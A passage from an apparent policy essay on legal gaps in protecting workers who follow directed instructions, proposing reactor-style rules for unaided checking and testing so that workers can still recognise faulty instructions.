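Lawmakers have concentrated on the third step, which makes sense if workers mostly see faults and comply out of fear. The table's column on judging is almost empty. None of these rules requires employers to keep directed workers able to tell a sound instruction from a faulty one, and only the reactor rules test anyone's skill after initial training. If the deskilling argument is even partly right, workers could gain every right in the table while becoming less able to tell when to use them.

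The last step also has a gap, because most of the review the law provides covers decisions about workers, such as suspensions or warnings, and not the instructions they receive. If Mona's baristas had worked under all of these laws at once, they could have challenged their own dismissal, but the laws would not have required anyone to cancel the egg order.

Lawmakers could fill both gaps largely by adapting existing rules. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people must be able to detect, rather than on hours. Together with a duty to answer workers' objections to instructions, these requirements would cover all four steps, at least for faults that workers have the information to see. They would be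 excessive for most warehouses and cafés, but easier to defend where a faulty instruction could seriously harm people outside the firm, since employers there, judging by the model, have the least reason to adopt them voluntarily.
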